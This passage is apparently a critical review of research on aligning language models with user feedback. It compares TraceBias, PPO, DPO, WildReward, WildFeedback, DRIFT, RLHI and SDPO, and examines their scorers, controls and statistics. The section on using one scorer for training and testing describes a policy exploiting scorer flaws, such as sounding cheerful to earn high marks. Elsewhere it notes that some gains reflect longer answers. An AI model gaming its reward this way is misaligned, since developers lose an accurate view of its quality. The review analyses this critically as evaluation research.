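No real users took part. In the *Responsible NLP Checklist* for the published version of the paper, Zhang (2026) answered "no" when asked whether the work used human annotators or human subjects. The follow-ups were scripted. The approving one began "Great! You gave a correct answer" and the disapproving one included "Stop giving such terrible and misleading feedback!"

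These scripts avoid the ambiguity of real follow-ups. They also weaken the comparison between graded and binary feedback, because two stock messages, one enthusiastic and one furious, carry about as much information as a thumbs up and a thumbs down. Any finer grades in the training signal came from the scorers, not from differences in how satisfied anyone was.

Zhang trained the ARF scorer on this feedback and then used it to label the data for the other methods. The preference pairs appear to have been variants of the same text with different words swapped for synonyms. In each pair, the variant with the higher ARF score became the preferred one.

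The experiment used four models: Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters each, Gemma 2 with 2 billion and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. The main comparison used four datasets: Alpaca, GSM8K, StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) and TopicalChat (conversations). Zhang used LoRA, which trains only small matrices added to the model, on two consumer graphics cards.

### The reported results

In the main comparison, TraceBias led PPO by 3.3% and DPO by 7.6% on average, as measured by the scorer. These averages stayed the same between versions of the paper, but the description of the results changed. Zhang's first version mentions "isolated tasks where PPO or DPO perform better", while the October version reports TraceBias ahead on every task and model size. The October abstract also describes the average lead over DPO as an improvement of "up to 7.6%", and Zhang (2026) repeats this phrase in the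 version published at ACL, a major computational linguistics conference.

In two further tests, an outside language model compared each trained model's answers with those of the model before training. The table shows how often the trained model won.

| Source of the preference labels | Judge | PPO | DPO | KTO | TraceBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, on StrategyQA | DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 49% | – | 52% |
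| People, on HH-RLHF | GPT-5 | – | 57% | 51% | 54% |

With DeepSeek's labels, TraceBias won most often. But the settings suggest that each figure rests on about 100 questions. If so, each has a standard error of about 5 points, and TraceBias's 3-point lead over DPO could easily be chance. PPO won 43% of its comparisons against the starting model and lost 50%, so the judge rated the model slightly worse after PPO training than before, which makes PPO an easy baseline to beat here.

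HH-RLHF was the only test with human judgements, and DPO scored higher than TraceBias on it. Zhang attributes this to DPO doing best with reliable human labels and TraceBias coping better with noise. But the HH-RLHF labels are not especially clean. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) treats them as probably noisy and finds that methods designed for noisy pairs do well on this dataset. A simpler explanation is that humans, not the ARF scorer, chose the preferred answers in HH-RLHF. DPO's lead is also only 3 points, so the two methods may be equally good.

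Zhang also reports a "preference score" for both tests, on a scale that makes small differences look larger. With DeepSeek's labels, PPO scored 30.3, DPO 32.8 and TraceBias 36.9. These scores add up to 100, as do the three for HH-RLHF, so they are apparently shares of a total. For the charts of individual models, Zhang used a softmax with a temperature of 0.1, which magnifies small gaps. If the same softmax produced these shares, the lead of TraceBias over DPO corresponds to a difference of about 0.01 in the underlying score. It is also unclear whether the 3.3% and 7.6% are differences between such shares or improvements in the score itself.

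The paper's sample answers mostly show changes in style. When asked whether compact discs made computer games more popular, Llama 3.2 originally listed several factors. After TraceBias training, it answered "Yes" and gave a short reason. Zhang credits the trained model's description of Romeo with a format closer to the dataset's reference answer. Developers who want that format could train the model directly on the reference answers, without user feedback.

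### One scorer for training and testing

The scorer that supplied the training signal also measured the results. Zhang has a serious argument for this choice: LLM judges' verdicts vary with the prompt wording, model and random seed, which can obscure the differences between training methods. A fixed scorer removes this variation. Every method had the same scorer and the same test questions, none of which appeared in training. Zhang's stated aim was to find which method best approaches a given target. The DeepSeek and GPT-5 comparisons served as an additional check.

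This is a reasonable way to compare algorithms, but it cannot show that users would prefer the results. New test questions prevent a model from succeeding by memorising answers, but not from exploiting a flaw that affects the scorer on every question. If the scorer overrates cheerful phrasing, a policy can learn to sound cheerful and get high marks on questions it has never seen. This over-optimisation would look like progress in a test that uses the same scorer. Zhang suggests that the Double Average Method prevents such exploitation, but only an independent measure of quality could show that.

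The shared scorer also gives some methods an advantage. PPO and TraceBias generate new answers and train on the exact score each one receives, while DPO learns only which of two fixed texts scored higher. When the same scorer then grades the test, the methods trained on its scores have had more opportunity to learn what it rates highly. The two tests with outside judges are less exposed to this problem, and TraceBias had no clear lead over DPO in either of them. Zhang lists the lack of human evaluation as a limitation and proposes blind tests with people as future work.

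### What the comparison leaves untested

TraceBias's 3.3% lead over PPO is not evidence for or against graded labels, because PPO also trained on a real-valued score. The two methods differ in how they turn a score into an update. TraceBias subtracts the score of a stored answer, averages over tokens and does not clip, and any of these could account for the lead.

The comparison with DPO does involve a binary signal, but much else differs. DPO trained on fixed pairs of synonym-swapped text, while TraceBias trained on answers the policy had just generated. Automatic synonym replacement often produces awkward wording, and a model can learn little about writing better answers from a preference between two awkward paraphrases. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) cites evidence that DPO is more sensitive than PPO to data quality, and that its performance drops more when the training text differs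 from the text the model was originally trained on.

Tuning may also have affected the results. Zhang gave all three algorithms the same learning rate, although their losses are on different scales. For the test with DeepSeek's labels, Zhang raised the rate tenfold, and DPO went from well behind PPO to slightly ahead of it. The labels changed too, so the learning rate may not be the cause, but the reversal shows how unstable the baselines were.

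A direct test of graded feedback would be to run TraceBias twice on the same answers, once with the full scores and once with each score rounded to +1 or −1. The rounded version might lose little, since Ethayarajh and colleagues' simplified PPO did well with that kind of two-valued reward. Zhang's tests of individual components cover experience replay, token averaging and rescoring, but not rounding the scores, or dropping the running total to see whether trajectories help at all.

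The head-to-head comparison also left out the adaptive part of the method. Zhang held the scorer fixed to keep the comparison fair, and separately tested its ability to follow changing preferences. No experiment ran the full cycle in which users react to answers, the scorer learns from their reactions, the policy trains on its scores, and users then react to the new policy.

### How PPO and DPO compare elsewhere

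PPO beat DPO by about 4%, judging by Zhang's averages. Ivison and colleagues also compared the two methods, training 13-billion-parameter models on the same data and testing them on 11 benchmarks. PPO did better on all five preference datasets, but by only 0.7 points on average.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
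| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

The average hides larger differences in both directions. PPO scored 2.9 points higher on coding and 2.5 points lower on truthfulness, so a comparison can favour either method depending on what it measures.

The choice of data mattered much more than the choice of algorithm. When Ivison and colleagues trained with DPO on a wider range of datasets, average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. One of these datasets, UltraFeedback, contains an overall grade for each answer and separate grades for qualities such as truthfulness. When they chose the preferred answer by the average of the separate grades, the score was 61.0, compared with 60.3 when they used the overall grade. More detailed grading may therefore help a little even when DPO uses only the resulting order.

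*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, also concludes that data matters more than the algorithm. It recommends PPO when the preference data covers a limited range of answers, and DPO when the data is varied and high-quality. The survey says Ivison and colleagues showed that DPO can match PPO given good data. Their results don't quite support this, since PPO's lead was as large on UltraFeedback, their best dataset, as on any other.

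Neither PPO nor DPO is reliably better at the size of Zhang's models. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) tested both on eight kinds of task, such as maths and writing. On Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, which Zhang also used, DPO raised the model's score from 6.33 to 6.45, while PPO lowered it slightly to 6.23. On SmolLM-3B, PPO scored higher, with 4.94 to DPO's 4.70. A single bad result can also distort a comparison like this. ORPO, another method that trains directly on preference pairs, equalled DPO on SmolLM but scored only 2.12 on Llama, probably because the training failed.

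Results also depend on the task. In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, DPO was weak at summarisation, while PPO was weak on the HH-RLHF dialogues. The paper's new method beat PPO on those dialogues in 57% of comparisons, using the same preference model, but only matched DPO. This suggests that Zhang's DPO result on HH-RLHF is a fairly demanding baseline, and that the missing PPO result might have been lower.

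Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, explain why the ranking changes. They compare what DPO and methods that train a reward model first can achieve with unlimited data and perfect training. The two approaches do equally well if the reward model can represent people's true reward and the policy can represent the best possible behaviour. If only the policy is too limited, training a reward model first does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better, because it still optimizes the policy for the true reward. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well, because it doesn't use a separate reward model.

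With limited data, a reward model can also need far fewer labels than DPO. Shi, Song and colleagues construct a task with d features, of which only k affect the reward. With n labels, DPO's error is at least proportional to d/n, while the reward model's can be as low as about k log d / n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, these quantities are 1,000/n and about 70/n, ignoring constant factors.

Zhang's main comparison comes close to the case in which only the policy falls short. The test defines quality as the scorer's output, so the scorer is the true reward, and PPO and TraceBias had direct access to it. The policies were small models with a limited number of adjustable parameters, so they probably could not represent the best possible behaviour. Under these conditions, the theory predicts that DPO will do no better than a well-trained PPO, and possibly worse. It doesn't predict the size of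 the gap, but DPO could have trailed on this test even if the follow-ups had contained no useful information about satisfaction.

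## Training on scores and pairs drawn from real conversations

Zhang's follow-ups came from a script. Other teams have taken messages that real people typed to chatbots, mostly from WildChat, turned each message into a score or a preference pair, and trained models on the results.

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing graded satisfaction on real data. They trained a reward model directly on users' follow-ups, without preference pairs.

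### From follow-ups to five levels

The researchers began with a WildChat release of 4.8 million conversations. They kept only English and Chinese ones, and removed very short requests, very long conversations, and requests that depended on images, web searches or missing documents. An open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, then assigned each remaining follow-up to one of five levels. The replies in the table are invented.

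| Level | Reply to an answer about boiling an egg | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | "No, that's useless" | 1 |
| Error correction | "I asked for soft-boiled, not hard-boiled" | 2 |
| Neutral or unclear | "How do I peel it?" | Discarded |
| Positive engagement | "Interesting, would that work for duck eggs?" | 3 |
| Explicit satisfaction | "Perfect, thanks" | 4 |

In an initial sample of 10,000 follow-ups, gpt-oss-120b classed 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. Peng and colleagues therefore looked for more positive examples among the neutral messages. If a neutral message was within two turns of a positive one and closely resembled it, they relabelled it as positive, assuming the user was still pleased. This assumption held in 18 of the 20 cases they checked. The relabelling added 12,310 positive examples, an increase of 29%.

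They also corrected 572 labels where the user had complained because the chatbot rightly refused a harmful request. After they discarded the remaining neutral messages, about 186,000 examples were left. A manual check of 100 found little noise.

The figures imply that roughly 55,000 of the 186,000 examples are positive, or nearly 30%. In the initial sample, only about one in 18 of the messages that expressed a judgement was positive, and relabelling accounts for only 12,310 of the additional positive examples. Others may come from the labelling instructions, which let gpt-oss-120b judge the answer for itself when a user's message was unclear, marking a good answer as positive engagement and a poor one as rejection. An unknown share of the labels therefore records the model's opinion of the answer rather than the user's.

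### Learning from ordered labels

WildReward learns from these scores by ordinal regression, a method for labels that have an order but no fixed spacing. The reward model reads a conversation and an answer, then estimates three probabilities: that the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The loss adds up how surprised the model is by the right answer to each of these yes-or-no questions:

loss = −Σ log(probability given to the right answer)

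score = 1 + P(above 1) + P(above 2) + P(above 3)

Suppose the model gives the short egg answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, so the answer's score is 2.6. The loss depends on how the user reacted.

| User's reaction | Above 1, above 2, above 3? | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (rejection) | No, no, no | 3.32 |
| 2 (correction) | Yes, no, no | 1.13 |
| 3 (engagement) | Yes, yes, no | 0.72 |
| 4 (satisfaction) | Yes, yes, yes | 2.92 |

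A near miss is penalized less than a prediction at the wrong end of the scale. A method that treated the four levels as unrelated categories would ignore their order.

Peng and colleagues point out that ordinal regression does not assume equal steps between levels. That is true of the training loss, but the final score treats the steps as equal because each question can add at most one point, so moving from rejection to correction counts as much as moving from engagement to satisfaction.

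### Accuracy and calibration

The researchers trained versions of WildReward from Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and compared them with eight existing reward models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, which had learned mainly from preference pairs. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

| Test | WildReward-8B | Range of the eight other models |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 84.8–95.1 |
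| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5 | 70.5–92.2 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4 | 71.5–80.0 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7 | 42.1–62.8 |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5 | 59.2–64.6 |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 60.6–64.4 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 59.7–70.2 |

WildReward did best on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can choose the factually correct answer despite misleading cues such as length and formatting. Peng and colleagues suggest that real users' complaints about long, wrong answers teach the model to discount length. On PPE's human preferences, the test closest to ordinary user taste, WildReward ranked fifth of nine models.

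The explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it. Most of the rival models started from models older than Qwen3, such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2, and the researchers did not train a Qwen3 model on preference pairs. The stronger starting model and the judgements from gpt-oss-120b could each account for some of WildReward's accuracy.

WildReward was also well calibrated. A calibrated model that is 80% confident in its choices is right about 80% of the time. The researchers converted the score gap between two answers into a confidence level and found that confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 2.8 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for ArmoRM, the only other model they report. Accuracy rose to 87% on the roughly half of pairs whose scores differed by at least 0.2.

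A further test measured whether scores are comparable across prompts. The Bradley-Terry loss compares answers to one prompt at a time, so it doesn't train a reward model to score answers about an egg recipe and a legal question on a common scale. Ordinal regression does, because every label refers to the same four levels. On 948 held-out conversations, WildReward separated answers that users liked from answers they disliked better than the other reward models did.

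This test favoured WildReward because the test labels came from much the same pipeline as WildReward's training data. Two of the researchers also removed any complaint that either of them considered a matter of personal preference. The test therefore measures whether a reward model can recognise generally bad answers, and leaves out the individual tastes that make users' own feedback attractive.

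Correcting the 572 labels that came from mistaken complaints, only 0.3% of the data, greatly changed how the reward model treated refusals. When the 4-billion-parameter model had to choose between refusing a harmful request and complying, it preferred the refusal 90.4% of the time with the corrections and 28.5% without them. But the corrections also made the model worse at harmless requests, where it preferred the helpful answer 72.0% of the time, down from 97.0%.

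### Using the scores to train a policy

Peng and colleagues then used WildReward to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 20,000 prompts with online DPO, in which the answer pairs come from the model as it changes during training. For each prompt, the model generated eight new answers, WildReward scored them, and DPO trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest. In an offline version, the researchers collected four answers to each prompt before training began.

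| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | MATH-500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 | 55.7 | 49.6 | 58.1 |
| Offline DPO with WildReward | 33.8 | 55.4 | 48.6 | 58.6 |
| Online DPO with ArmoRM | 37.9 | 57.7 | 49.4 | 60.4 |
| Online DPO with WildReward | 41.3 | 63.5 | 51.6 | 62.6 |

WildReward produced a better policy than ArmoRM, although ArmoRM scores higher on RewardBench. Training on fresh answers mattered even more than the choice of reward model, since the same reward model produced almost no improvement offline.

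The last step used DPO, which discards the scores and considers only which of the two answers ranked higher. The researchers did not try PPO or a similar algorithm, which would have used the scores, because such training is expensive and hard to keep stable.

WildReward shows that users' follow-ups can train a competitive reward model, but its results don't show that four levels are better than two. Testing that would require retraining the reward model with rejection and correction merged into "bad", and engagement and satisfaction merged into "good". Peng and colleagues argue that a classifier trained on binary satisfaction labels cannot rank answers, but such a classifier outputs a probability, which is a graded score. The Bradley-Terry model similarly turns binary labels into real-valued rewards.

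### Turning a complaint into a preference pair

A complaint identifies a bad answer, but DPO also needs a better one to compare it with. Three projects created the better answer in different ways.

| Method | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| WildFeedback, GPT-4 version | GPT-4's answer, guided by a summary of the user's preferences | The answer that drew the complaint |
| WildFeedback, own-answer version | The policy's answer, guided by the same summary | The policy's answer without the summary |
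| DRIFT | A fresh answer from the current policy | The answer that drew the complaint |
| RLHI, user-guided rewrites | The model's revision after reading the follow-up | The model's original answer |
| RLHI, user-based rewards | The highest-scoring of many new answers | The lowest-scoring |

Suppose a user replies "far too long" to the four paragraphs about egg proteins. In WildFeedback, GPT-4 reads the conversation and writes a preference, such as "the user prefers concise answers". GPT-4 or the model being trained then answers the original question again, with instructions that include this preference and a warning to keep the response safe. Shi and colleagues produced 20,281 pairs with GPT-4's answers, and between 9,194 and 11,509 pairs for each of three smaller models that wrote their own answers.

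The team checked 500 pairs using GPT-4 as the judge, which often favoured the unguided answer unless it was given the user's preferences as a checklist. With the checklist, it judged that over 70% of GPT-4's guided answers matched what the user wanted better than the rejected answers did, compared with only about half of the smaller models' guided answers. The team discarded the smaller models' pairs that failed this check and kept all of GPT-4's pairs.

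*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reuses the complaints that WildFeedback had already detected. It first trains the policy on 491 cases in which a user complained and was then satisfied by a revised answer. It then trains in rounds. In each round, the latest version of the policy writes a new answer to every request that led to a complaint, and DPO trains it to prefer this answer to the old one. In the standard version, the policy's prompt for the new answer includes the complaint and an instruction to improve.

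DRIFT keeps the old answer in each pair so that the training signal stays strong. If both answers came from the current policy, they would tend to become similar, and raising the probability of one while lowering the probability of the other would largely cancel out. Wang and colleagues prove that DRIFT's training steps improve true quality on average, provided the new answer is better than the old one often enough. DRIFT does not check this condition, because it uses no judge or reward model.

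*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods from Meta, together called Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI). A language model first summarises each user's past messages into a "persona" of up to five points about how that user likes to be answered. In the rewrite method, the model revises its answer in response to the user's follow-up message. The reward method also covers requests that drew no reaction from the user. The model writes 64 answers to each request, and an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scores them with the persona in its input. Both methods train the policy with the persona in its prompt.

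The team wanted to avoid training Llama on ChatGPT's words, so they kept the users' messages in WildChat and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrite ChatGPT's replies. The users' complaints therefore refer to replies that are no longer in the data. Llama had the surrounding conversation as context, which may have kept many exchanges coherent, but a user who found ChatGPT's reply too short might have been happy with Llama's.

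All of these methods end with DPO on binary pairs, so the user's words affect training only through the answers and rewards they help produce.

### Gains with and without users' feedback

Each method improved on the model it started from, but any extra preference training might have produced part of that improvement. The table therefore compares each method with a similar run without the feedback.

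| Method | Test | Starting model | Control | With user feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildFeedback | AlpacaEval, average of six runs | 25.3 | 33.3 | 35.0 |
| DRIFT, 7 billion parameters | WildBench | 48.7 | 50.3 | 51.7 |
| DRIFT, 14 billion parameters | WildBench | 55.1 | 59.3 | 58.3 |
| RLHI, rewrites | Win rate against ChatGPT | 32.5 | 46.3 | 52.0 |
| RLHI, persona rewards | Win rate against ChatGPT | 32.5 | 47.9 | 51.3 |

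WildFeedback and DRIFT use UltraFeedback as their control, since its preference labels come from GPT-4 instead of users. RLHI compares its rewrites with answers the model writes on a second try without seeing its old answer or the complaint. It compares its rewards with those from the same reward model without the persona.

**WildFeedback.** The six runs cover three models (Phi 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2), each trained once on GPT-4's answers and once on its own. Training on WildFeedback gained 9.7 points, and training on UltraFeedback gained about 8.0. The difference of about 1.7 points may not come from the users' complaints, because the two datasets also contain different requests. Shi and colleagues describe WildFeedback as consistently better, but Qwen 2 scored slightly higher on AlpacaEval with UltraFeedback when GPT-4 wrote the answers (40.6 against 39.4).

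The researchers also built a test from 540 held-out WildChat requests, chosen to represent common preferences. Llama 3 trained on WildFeedback with GPT-4's answers beat the version trained on UltraFeedback in 45.5% of comparisons and lost 38.8%. When the judge could see a checklist of what the original user had wanted, the win rate rose to 50.8%. Judging with checklists comes closer to measuring what users care about, although the checklists came from the same procedure as the training data. In a separate check, GPT-4 agreed with people's checklist-guided verdicts 57% of the time, while people agreed with one another 63% of the time.

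Answers from a stronger model were useful but not essential. Training on GPT-4's answers gave better AlpacaEval results than training on the policy's own for Phi 3 (34.9 against 29.0) and Llama 3 (34.2 against 30.1), but worse results for Qwen 2 (39.4 against 42.6). Even when the policy wrote the answers, GPT-4 detected the complaints, summarised the preferences and filtered the pairs.

Wang and colleagues compared DRIFT with two other iterative training methods on Qwen2.5 models. The 7-billion-parameter model's WildBench score fell from 48.7 to 46.2 after two rounds of iterative DPO, in which the policy wrote both answers in each pair. The score fell to 37.9 with SPIN, which used praised answers from the logs as the preferred ones and the policy's own answers as the rejected ones.

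The researchers attribute SPIN's decline to its reliance on a fixed set of praised answers. A simpler explanation may be that SPIN trained Qwen2.5 to imitate a weaker model. The logs come from earlier GPT models, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scores only 30.0 on WildBench.

The same fact may also explain DRIFT's success. If most of the logged answers were worse than Qwen2.5's, DRIFT would have gained by rejecting them whether or not anyone had complained. Rejecting ChatGPT answers that drew no complaint would test this directly. The UltraFeedback results suggest that complaints are not essential, since the larger model improved more without them. The content of the complaints also mattered little. The 7-billion-parameter policy scored 51.0 on WildBench when it wrote its new answers without seeing the complaint, and the standard version scored 51.7.

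Some of the gain reflects longer answers. On AlpacaEval, DRIFT raised the smaller model's win rate by 9.0 points, but by only 3.0 after correction for length. The same correction cut the larger model's gain from 8.7 points to 1.4, and that model's answers on WildBench had become 22% longer.

In Meta's RLHI, including the user's complaint raised the rewrite method's win rate by 5.7 points, and including the user's persona raised the reward method's win rate by 3.4 points. These are the clearest gains from users' feedback, because the controls used the same requests and almost the same procedure. OpenAI's o3 judged the answers by choosing the one that the user would prefer, based on a persona drawn from the user's earlier conversations.

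The advantage nearly disappeared on standard tests that don't involve a particular user. The complaint raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.7 to 35.2, and the persona raised it from 77.0 to 77.9. On Arena-Hard, the difference was 1.2 points for the complaint and −0.1 points for the persona. The model therefore seems to have learned mostly about individual taste from users' feedback, rather than general quality.

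Jin and colleagues also asked ten people to compare answers for 50 conversation turns each. Participants preferred the rewrite-trained model to the original Llama in 72.6% of cases, and the reward-trained model to the original Llama in 74.0%. This confirms that both methods improved the model, but it doesn't show that users' feedback was responsible, because the participants did not rate the controls.

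Most of the rewrite method's gains depended on filtering. The team discarded rewrites that the reward model scored below the original answer, then applied further filters meant to remove unclear prompts. They report that the method gained 23.4 points on the user-based test with filtering and only 2.5 without it. On the standard tests, the gains were 17.7 and 3.3. The reward model used for filtering is one of the eight conventional models that WildReward was compared with, so the method depends heavily on older preference data.

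The researchers had no real conversations about mathematics, so they simulated a user. They took 10,000 incorrect solutions in which human annotators had marked the mistakes and used a script to generate comments, for example that step 3 seemed to contain an error. Training on solutions revised in response to these comments raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. Real users seldom locate mistakes so reliably, and the study had no control in which the model tried again without the comment.

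Both WildReward and RLHI benefited from having many different users. When Peng and colleagues held the amount of data constant, reward models trained on ten times as many users performed better. Jin and colleagues found the same when they compared 1,268 users with ten. This advantage of conversation logs over small groups of paid labelers does not depend on how finely the feedback is graded.

### When the content of a complaint makes training worse

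Liu and colleagues, who annotated feedback in WildChat and LMSYS, tested more directly whether the content of a complaint helps. They collected requests that had led to negative feedback and had GPT-4o-mini answer them in two ways. One version used only the original request as input, while the other also included the old answer and the complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the new answers, using 20,000 conversations for each version.

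For comparison, they also trained models in two other ways. One used GPT-4o-mini's answers to randomly chosen requests. The other used KTO, with the original answers that drew praise as good examples and those that drew complaints as bad ones. A GPT-4 judge scored the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 two-part questions, and on 500 harder questions from WildBench, where scores can be negative. The table shows the results with WildChat data.

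| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praise and complaints only (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers guided by the complaints | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

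Both models scored higher on MT-Bench but lower on WildBench when training used the complaints. Vicuna rose from 6.38 to 6.86 on MT-Bench but fell from 28.0 to 23.4 on WildBench, below its starting score. With LMSYS data, the WildBench scores also fell, while MT-Bench scores improved slightly for Vicuna and did not change for Mistral. Results varied little enough between training runs that chance is an unlikely explanation.

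KTO, which used only whether the feedback was positive or negative, gave mixed results. It helped Mistral, especially with WildChat data, but barely affected Vicuna's performance on MT-Bench and worsened it on WildBench with both datasets. The detector's frequent mistakes may have contributed to these mixed results.

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for why the results differ between the tests. Learning from past failures may help with easy tasks but not with hard ones. Alternatively, the training may teach a model to guess what users want but haven't said, which is harmful when the instructions are complete. WildBench prompts average about 500 tokens, against 92 for MT-Bench, and tend to specify what the user wants.

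The way the training examples were built supports the idea about unstated wishes. Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg and, after reading the answer, adds that they live in the mountains. The guided answer allows for altitude, but the model being trained sees only the original question, so it learns to bring up mountains when nobody has mentioned them. That may do little harm when the question is short and vague, but a detailed request leaves less for the model to guess.

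A reward model's scores support the same conclusion. When the model saw only the original request, it scored the guided answer above the unguided one in only 19% of LMSYS cases and 9% of WildChat cases. Similarly, GPT-4 often preferred WildFeedback's unguided answers until it saw the checklist. But even when the reward model could read the user's complaint, the guided answer won just 48% and 44% of the time, so by this model's scores it had no advantage even on the point the user had raised.

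Two differences in method could explain why Meta's rewrites did better. Meta included the persona in the policy's prompt, which provided some of the reasons for a change, and used a reward model to remove rewrites that seemed worse than the original. Liu and colleagues trained on every rewrite and gave the model only the request. Without filtering, Meta's gain was also small.

### How much comes from the stronger model

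GPT-4o-mini's answers account for most of the improvement in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. Mistral's WildBench score rose from −19.0 to 56.2 when it imitated GPT-4o-mini's answers to random requests, with no user feedback. Selecting requests that had drawn complaints did not improve the score, and including the complaints lowered it by about 20 points. The main exception is Vicuna's gain of 0.77 on MT-Bench, of which GPT-4o-mini's unguided answers supplied 0.29 and the complaints added 0.48.

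A better model also fixes many problems without being given the user's complaint. GPT-4o-mini's answers, written without the complaint, beat the originals in 81% of LMSYS cases and 89% of WildChat cases, even when the reward model took the complaint into account. When the original chatbots replied to the complaints, their second answers beat their first in only 58% of LMSYS cases and 74% of WildChat cases.

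Complaints about an old chatbot may therefore be of little use for training a newer one. DRIFT's results with Gemma 3 fit this pattern. Gemma 3 began with a higher WildBench score than either Qwen2.5 model, and its score rose from 60.8 to 61.7 after one round but fell back to 60.9 after two. Training a model on complaints about its own recent answers would be a fairer test of users' feedback, but it requires access to a chatbot in use.

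## Training on the words of the feedback

Satisfaction scores and preference pairs leave out the reason for a complaint. Several methods instead show a language model the written feedback during training and rely on the model to infer what was wrong with the answer.

### Imitating revised answers

This line of work began with *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), which brought GPT-3's summaries to roughly human level with 100 pieces of human feedback. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to 5,000 comments and named it imitation learning from language feedback. A paid annotator describes the worst fault in a summary, a language model writes five revisions, and the same model picks the one that best follows the comment. GPT-3 then learns to imitate the chosen revisions. The method needed a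 large model. When asked to remove particular words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the 6.7-billion-parameter version.

One round of this training produced worse summaries than generating 64 and picking the best with a reward model trained on binary comparisons. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone, and human judges preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones about half the time. In a companion experiment on programming, *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (2023), human comments raised the share of problems solved by 10 percentage points, while comments written by a language model helped far less.

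### Rereading an answer with the follow-up in view

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without the revised answer. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has the policy read the answer it already gave, once with the conversation up to that point and once with the user's follow-up added to the prompt. The added text introduces the follow-up as a future message and tells the model to use it as a guide. The model writes nothing new. It only computes how probable each token of the old answer is in each case, and the change becomes that token's advantage:

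advantage = log[P(token, knowing the follow-up) / P(token, not knowing it)]

Both probabilities are conditional on the earlier tokens of the answer. Training then raises or lowers each token's probability accordingly. It uses no reward model, satisfaction score or second answer.

In an example from the paper, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet," and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic.

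| Token | Not knowing the complaint | Knowing the complaint | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.12 |
| , | 0.50 | 0.02 | −3.22 |
| water | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| is | 0.98 | 0.97 | −0.01 |
| wet | 0.95 | 0.93 | −0.02 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The comma receives nearly all the penalty because the model should have stopped there. After the comma, "water is wet" is the natural continuation, whether or not anyone has complained. Training makes the comma less likely after "YES", which leaves more probability for ending the answer. A satisfaction score of −0.8 for the whole answer would also have made "YES" less likely, although it was the one word the user wanted.

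Kleine Buening and colleagues also describe the method as self-distillation, in which a model that hasn't seen the follow-up (the student) learns to imitate a copy of itself that has (the teacher). They prove that matching the teacher's probabilities gives the same training step, on average, as using the advantages above.

In their examples, the advantages are mostly what a reader would expect. When a user asks for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Hey" and "Just" get strongly negative values. When the user instead asks for the product of two numbers, every value is close to zero, so an unrelated message hardly affects training. The method therefore doesn't require deciding in advance whether a follow-up is feedback, a step at which Liu and colleagues' detector often failed.

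Even when a follow-up is relevant, the method can train the student to apply one user's circumstances, such as living in the mountains, to everyone. This can happen because the student is given only the original question, as in Liu and colleagues' guided rewrites.

### The latent-reward proposition

Does this procedure maximise anything a user would recognise as satisfaction? Kleine Buening and colleagues offer a proposition that it does, under idealised assumptions. They suppose that the user has a hidden reward r, which depends on the answer and on the user's next message, and that the user tends to write messages with a high reward:

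P(follow-up | answer) = P(follow-up) × e^r / Z(answer)

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. They also assume that the model, on seeing the follow-up, revises its probabilities exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes:

P(answer | follow-up) = P(answer) × P(follow-up | answer) / P(follow-up)

Dividing the second equation by P(answer) and taking logarithms gives the whole answer's advantage, r − log Z(answer). Its average over the messages the user might write is the answer's hidden reward minus log Z(answer). The researchers conclude that SDPO implicitly maximises the user's reward, up to a normalisation term.

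The normalisation term is a bigger problem than it looks because it varies with the answer, unlike the Z in DPO, which cancels. Suppose one answer would please the user two points more than another, whatever the user wrote next. Its r and its log Z are then both higher by 2, so the two answers have the same advantage.

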